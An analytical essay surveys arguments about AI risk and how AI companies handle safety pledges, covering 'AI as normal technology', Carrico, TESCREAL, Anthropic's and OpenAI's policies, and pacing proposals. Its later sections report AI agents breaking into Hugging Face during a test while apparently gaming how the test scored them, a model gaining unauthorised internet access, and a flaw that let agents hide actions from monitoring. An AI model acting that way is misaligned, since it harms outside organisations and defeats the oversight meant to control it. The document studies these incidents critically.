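### Why powerful AI might still change the world slowly

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect most of the delay in AI's economic effects to come after the inventions themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, and reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that many things have to go right before a more capable system becomes useful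 to the economy, and that this will take decades. For example, a hospital that buys a better diagnostic program still has to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalled someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months.

This view leads to a much milder policy than prohibition. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* recommends improving resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and promoting the spread of useful AI. He and Kapoor see no need to plan for superintelligence yet. Their essay, as quoted in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, argues that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity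 or computers. They think that if superintelligence arrives, people will then be better able to prepare for what comes next.

That advice is sensible if there will be time to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there will be, because they think nobody would survive the first serious failure. Slow adoption also protects less against some dangers than others. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but a criminal can use it at once, and an AI company can use its newest model for its own research as soon as training ends. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) told a conference that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", but he was describing customers, who are not the people most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

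Other critics object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, points out that Narayanan seems to expect that within a few decades machines will be able to replace people in much of what they do. If so, he disagrees with the singularitarians mostly about speed and danger, and many people would still find his forecast extraordinary.

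In the conference address *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes that possibility seriously, although he denies that any achievement in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. The framework applies only if no intelligence explosion occurs, so it cannot count as evidence against one.

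Whether AI can take over AI research matters more. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in 2026 by giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list the work in *At a glance*, an index of their essays, under the heading that agents "can't yet" do open-ended AI research. Two cases from one generation of models are a small sample and cannot show what the next generation will do. But the results suggest that choosing good questions and judging the answers may remain bottlenecks even after AI can write the code.

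Better evidence may not settle the dispute quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position as a worldview in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), and say that opposing worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. They also found it strange that readers had come round to their view after GPT-5 proved disappointing. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not make anyone abandon that view.

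If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be no launch before which someone must decide whether the probability of catastrophe is low enough. Safe guidance would consist of many separate rules for hospitals, banks, armies and schools, much as it did for electricity. There would be no singularity for the conditional claim to apply to, but its supporters could still work to prevent disasters through ordinary regulation.

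### Carrico's charge that the singularity replaces God

Dale Carrico, who teaches rhetoric at Berkeley, argued that hopes for the singularity were religious hopes in technical language. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched three promises to attributes of God. Superintelligence replaces omniscience, extreme longevity replaces omnipotence, and limitless wealth replaces perfect goodness. He thought these ideas appealed to people because of a fear of death and uncertainty, and that they were no more coherent than the divine attributes they replaced. Omniscience and omnipotence, for instance, seem to conflict, because a God who can do anything could presumably change a future that he already knows.

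Carrico's main complaint is political. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he argues that each promise draws attention away from a practical problem. People who might have worked on network security instead worry about making a future superintelligence friendly. Plans for immortality replace questions about access to medical care, and disputes over how to share wealth give way to the belief that machines will make sharing unnecessary. He also denies that "technology" in general can accelerate, because there are only particular tools, some improving and others stalled, which help some people and may harm others. In his view, calling progress inevitable hides the choices behind it. People were once told to expect nuclear energy too cheap to meter and paperless offices.

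For Carrico, it makes sense to ask whether the singularity is desirable only if we also ask who would benefit, what would be lost and who would bear the risk. The same questions apply to guidance, since a government and an AI company might both promise to guide AI safely while protecting different people.

But a resemblance to religion cannot show that a forecast is false. A commenter called Utilitarian pointed out under Carrico's post *The Superlative Summary* (2007) that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons. One has to examine the remedies to learn which works. Another commenter answered that nobody inside a cult would examine its claims impartially. This was a reasonable worry about a small movement, but philosophers and economists outside it have since examined the claims in detail, and some, like Thorstad, have rejected them.

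Carrico also wrote that Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence soon than a growing pile of sand was. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks faster chips alone would be enough to produce one, but it is less persuasive now that programs running on those chips can write working software.

### The TESCREAL critique

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, argue that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid answering for the harm they do. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises their thesis. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies.

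| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | An organised transhumanist movement that became prominent in the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence is coming, perhaps through an intelligence explosion |
| Cosmism | Humanity or its successors should spread through space and remake it |
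| Rationalism | People should learn to reason and decide better |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important in ethics |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation, Torres said the acronym saved space. Bostrom, for example, had links to nearly every movement on the list, and describing such links for each person would have made a paper unmanageable.

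Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism connects the ideology to eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to change populations over many generations by controlling who had children. Some also developed the idea of going beyond the human species. When genetic engineering and other technologies made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation, modern transhumanists took up that aim. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) reports that they also point to a preoccupation with IQ and to prominent figures' support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism.

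Gebru and Torres consider utopia and extinction "two sides of the same coin". In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said that accelerationists and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky imagine much the same wonderful future, with digital minds, immortality and the settlement of space, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In the formula for acceptable risk, the two groups agree about G, the value of success, and disagree about p, the probability of catastrophe.

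Neither camp's calculation has to include the harm that AI does before anyone achieves superintelligence. Let H be that harm, which people suffer whether or not the launch succeeds. The acceptable risk then falls to

(G − B − H)/(G − L).

With G at 2, B at 1 and L at 0, a harm of 0.2 lowers the limit from 50% to 40%. If G is 10, the same harm lowers it only from 90% to 88%. Present harm counts for less as the promised future gets better, which is close to what Gebru and Torres find objectionable. They cite the exploitation of workers, the environmental cost of huge models, and unsafe outputs that fall hardest on marginalised groups. The people who suffer these harms may get little of G.

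Gebru and Torres also think nobody can make such a system safe. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry. According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design the right tests for it. They want researchers to build systems with clear, limited purposes. The difficulty is real, but the argument may be too broad. An ordinary computer has no single purpose either, and societies manage its dangers by testing and regulating particular uses. The comparison weakens as systems begin to act without a person choosing each use.

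### Whether the bundle holds together

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, much as "liberal democracy" names what American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space.

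Even transhumanists disagree about the posthuman future. Apolline Taillandier's *"Staring into the Singularity" and other Posthuman Tales*, a study of mainly American sources since the 1960s, identifies three distinct transhumanist pictures of that future, each with its own account of who or what shapes history. All three still seem to share an interest in a superior cosmic destiny for humanity, so there is some truth in the idea of a bundle.

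Brennan's more important reply is that the dispute is really about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan argues that a longtermist who accepted this figure and saw no greater threat should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists think AI and other threats are more dangerous, so they do not campaign for such a ban. If they are wrong about AI, they could correct the mistake with better forecasts, without changing their ethics.

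The history of eugenics cannot settle those facts. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which work regardless of his aims. But his aims are a reason to check how later researchers use these methods and whom they treat as inferior. Someone who knows the history that Gebru and Torres describe might likewise ask whose idea of intelligence an AI company is trying to build and whose lives it expects to improve.

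Brennan's reply also doesn't settle the charge about accountability. A company may be right that superintelligence could kill everyone in 2040 and still use the warning to distract people from workers it underpaid this year. But the danger would be just as real if the company profited from mentioning it. Governments can investigate both the danger and the underpayment, but officials and journalists have limited time, and a threat to all humanity easily draws attention away from a complaint about wages.

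If Gebru and Torres are right, the "if" half of the claim fails, because no guidance would make an undefined, all-purpose machine safe or its benefits fair. The "only if" half would still hold, since they don't want anyone to build the machine without guidance. If they are right, it would also be unwise to leave guidance to the companies that profit from the technology. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which puts Torres close to Yudkowsky in practice. Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce such a moratorium without the threat of military force, and Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for accepting that threat.

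## What AI companies promised about safety and what they did

Gebru and Torres suspect that AI companies talk about safety to avoid answering for the harm they do. Some of the companies' promises are specific enough for outsiders to compare with their conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, both tell the public that advanced AI would be wonderful if people guide it safely. Both also once named circumstances in which they would stop or step aside.

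### The hope and the danger

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years what biologists would otherwise achieve in fifty to a hundred. He thought this might double the human lifespan, as in one of Jones's models.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman was hopeful. He wrote that the takeoff had already started, and he expected people to get used to each new wonder as it arrived. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and share it widely so that no person, company or country had too much of it. Under this plan, alignment has to be solved before superintelligence is widely shared, but it is less clear whether it has to be solved before superintelligence is built.

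In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described the dangers of AI by imagining that fifty million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times faster than everyone else, suddenly appeared in one country in about 2027. Other governments would worry that the newcomers had hostile aims, or that terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale. A dictator could use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put most other people out of work, and the speed of change would bring unforeseen dangers.

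Amodei does not think that powerful AI must turn against people. Some pessimists argue that training on many tasks will teach a machine to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that real models do not pursue one narrow goal and that they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. But he accepts a weaker argument for concern, which is that models behave in strange ways that developers do not predict, and a very capable model could do enormous harm if one of those behaviours was both persistent and destructive.

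Amodei concludes that humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Good odds could mean a 1% or a 30% risk of disaster, and anyone with a limit like Aaronson's 2% would need to know which. Häggström objects that Amodei dismisses the pessimists partly by appealing to his experience of building AI. If that experience gives Amodei reasons to expect a better outcome, Häggström thinks he owes the public a detailed explanation of them.

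### What happened to the early conditions

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition for doing so would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

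The promise addressed the right problem, because a race ends if the runner-up joins the leader. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were value-aligned, and a company that dislikes a rival can easily decide that it doesn't qualify. In the next part of the Charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. That commitment gave it a reason to race until the promise took effect.

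OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) mentions the company's promise to stop competing, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns that was meant to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. According to Euronews (2026), the principles it published in April 2026 no longer include the promise. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. Sharing it might prevent a dictatorship without slowing the race to develop it.

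In 2024, OpenAI also cut its mission statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of the word "safely" with the restructuring. A mission statement's wording is weak evidence about conduct, since a company can keep the word and ignore it. The Charter's promise mattered more because it named something OpenAI would have to do.

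Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) made the company's AI development conditional on safety. It sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model's abilities grew faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei had complained in a footnote to his January essay that such rules easily become too rigid, because lines that seem important in advance can look silly later. That is a good reason to move a badly placed line, but it does not explain why a company's decision to stop should depend on how close its rivals are, since an unsafe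 model is equally dangerous either way.

### What the companies did after their systems broke out

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had also breached three outside organisations during tests.

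Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. On 1 September the company announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" danger level in its cybersecurity rules. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the most dangerous abilities restricted.

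Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet without permission, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and repairing weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had meanwhile found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100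 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Shelving a finished product cost OpenAI money, so its safety conditions were more than advertising. But each time it paused training, something had already gone wrong, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. A company can learn from a break-in at another firm, but if people get only one chance, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, pausing after a failure would be too late.

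### The employees' letter

About a week after the public learned that OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies released a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They also wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

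The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories wanted to prepare for slowing AI down later, and that people could sign without thinking the time had come. This was a weaker request than the one Gold (2026) described. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of AI.

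The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes disagreements among the developers who called for coordination. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the pacing tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive.

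The letter is still useful evidence that the fear is sincere, even if the companies use it in their marketing. The employees who wanted a way to slow down understand the technology, and many of them probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, and Meta declined to comment.

### How Amodei came to support slowing down

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology almost as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible. By June, Quartz (2026) reports, Anthropic was calling for a way for developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* justified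 this by saying that AI able to build its own successors could do enormous good but might also make it easier for people to lose control.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

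He proposed three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with nearly the access of an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

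Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time could barely act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause.

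The benefit of an extra two years depends on how quickly that research reduces the risk. If it removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in several of Bostrom's examples, two years would cut a 20% risk to about 16%. To halve the risk in two years, it would have to remove about 29% of the remaining risk each year. Amodei gives examples of useful research but doesn't estimate its speed, and nobody else has a reliable estimate.

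### Who agreed to slow down

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were part of an internal test.

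Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was more doubtful, although Meta's AI chief scientist had signed the employees' letter. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company has reasons to delay a model that might embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so self-interest alone would lead the company to take too little care.

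President Trump refused to slow AI down. The blogger Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. A government has little reason to join a slowdown designed to keep it behind. Yet the American and Chinese governments later agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on oversight.

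Some readers suspected that the essay was marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed a draft for a public share sale and xAI had raised $20 billion. A warning that AI may soon be extremely powerful can attract investors as well as frighten voters. It can also be sincere, and what the company gave up is a better test of that.

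### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continued.

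Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei's essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's February policy no longer promised a pause in so close a race, so the company did more than its rules required, but it could reverse the decision at any time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments and admitted that voluntary rules were not enough, because a single careless company could endanger everyone.

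As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, people have time to examine the model, and Anthropic may still use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days and let an official agency lengthen it further.

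A rule that makes each model wait N days before helping to build a more capable one allows at most 365/N generations a year, however fast the machines work. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, which is hardly a limit, while a 90-day wait allows only four. But a company could make many small improvements and claim that none counted as a new generation. Amodei's proposed law would cover only large gains in ability, so someone would have to define a large gain.

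He also wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities. This resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, except that an official would be in charge instead of the company. A law would also apply to Anthropic's rivals, at least in the United States, which would remove the company's main reason for dropping the pledge. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that critics thought even this was too weak, including Representative Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright.

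Evaluators' access has also been disappointing so far. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the commitment but writes that neither company has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. If outsiders cannot see enough to catch a broken promise, the public has to take the company's word that it kept its promises.

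### When the race argument works

Amodei's main defence of building AI at all is that others will build it anyway and may be less careful. Let p1 be the probability of catastrophe if a careful developer launches first, p2 the probability if its rival does, w the careful developer's chance of winning the race, and s the chance that the rival would launch if the careful developer dropped out. Racing reduces the total risk when

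w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2 < s × p2.

The table uses invented values, with p1 at 20% and p2 at 40%. The careful developer has an even chance of winning and the rival is certain to launch, except in rows that change these values.

| Situation | Risk if the careful developer races | Risk if it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 30% | 40% |
| The careful developer has only a 10% chance of winning | 38% | 40% |
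| Competition adds 15 percentage points to both developers' risks | 45% | 40% |
| The rival has only a 60% chance of launching alone | 30% | 24% |

The argument is sound in the first two rows. It fails in the third because a new competitor leaves everyone less time for safety. The industry's history suggests that this is a serious possibility. Worry about Google's power over AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and former OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety then founded Anthropic. Each new company could say that it was the careful one while adding another competitor to the race. The argument also fails in the last row, because the rival might have struggled to raise money or find the right ideas without a competitor's example to follow.

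Amodei replies that Anthropic makes its rivals safer, in what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is a good example of this. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do so. In the table's first row, setting an example that lowered the rival's risk from 40% to 30% would reduce the total from 30% to 25%. If Anthropic's progress also added five percentage points to both developers' risks, the total would return to 30%.

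Even where the race argument is sound, it shows only that racing is better than dropping out. A 30% risk of catastrophe is still far above what most people would accept. If both developers in the first row agreed to slow down and halved their risks, the total would fall to 15%, so the argument supports seeking an agreement as well as racing if they can't reach one.

A safety condition no longer restrains a company that treats being safer than its rivals as being safe enough. A company whose risk is 39% can justify going ahead because a rival's is 40%, and it could use the same argument at any level of danger. Anthropic's February policy has this weakness in close races. Amodei also states an absolute condition, writing that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". But Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how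 he would find out if he were wrong. The people who would have to find that out have careers and fortunes that depend on believing AI can be built safely.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. A universal pause would remove only the first objection. If he would still refuse, the race with authoritarian states is not his real reason for going ahead, and the argument is about how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it. Häggström fears that Amodei sees himself as a hero leading humanity through danger, and that such a person might launch superintelligence without asking anyone.

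Between countries, the argument depends on the size of the lead. If American companies are two years ahead of Chinese ones, they can together spend a year on safety and still finish first. Amodei accepts this reasoning and wants to deny China advanced chips so that the lead lasts. Theft of the American models would erase the lead, which is one reason to protect them before training better ones. But a lead improves safety only if the companies use the extra time for safety work. Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins, treats the lead as the goal, and on that view no lead is long enough to justify slowing down.

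### What the incidents reveal about outcomes by default

The young Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to do what was right without guidance. OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to break into another company, but that skill did not make them respect its property. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. The attack required no hatred or desire to rule the world, which fits the orthogonality thesis. OpenAI employs many safety researchers and tells its models not to behave like this, so the attack is evidence about weak guidance as well as about no guidance.

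But the attack does not refute Petersen's idea about much better reasoners, and it cannot show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Early failures are common in technologies that later become safe. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to prove very hard or manageable. If an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening if alignment is very hard and a 60% chance if it is manageable, then the attack should raise their probability that alignment is very hard only from 50% to 60%.

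The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, but the failure rate depends on how many tasks its agents carried out. The count also excludes incidents that nobody noticed, and the flaw that METR and Redwood found would have made some of them harder to notice.

Agar expects people to catch and correct clumsy machines, and people did catch the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find out. No one was hurt and there was time to repair the damage, but there would be no such time if a machine could do irreversible harm within a week.

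Amodei's claim that the risk depends on developers' choices is easier to test. If the models Anthropic trains after its delay are more capable than earlier ones but break out less often in the same tests, that would be evidence that better guidance works. The evaluators would also have to rule out that the models had merely become better at recognising a test.
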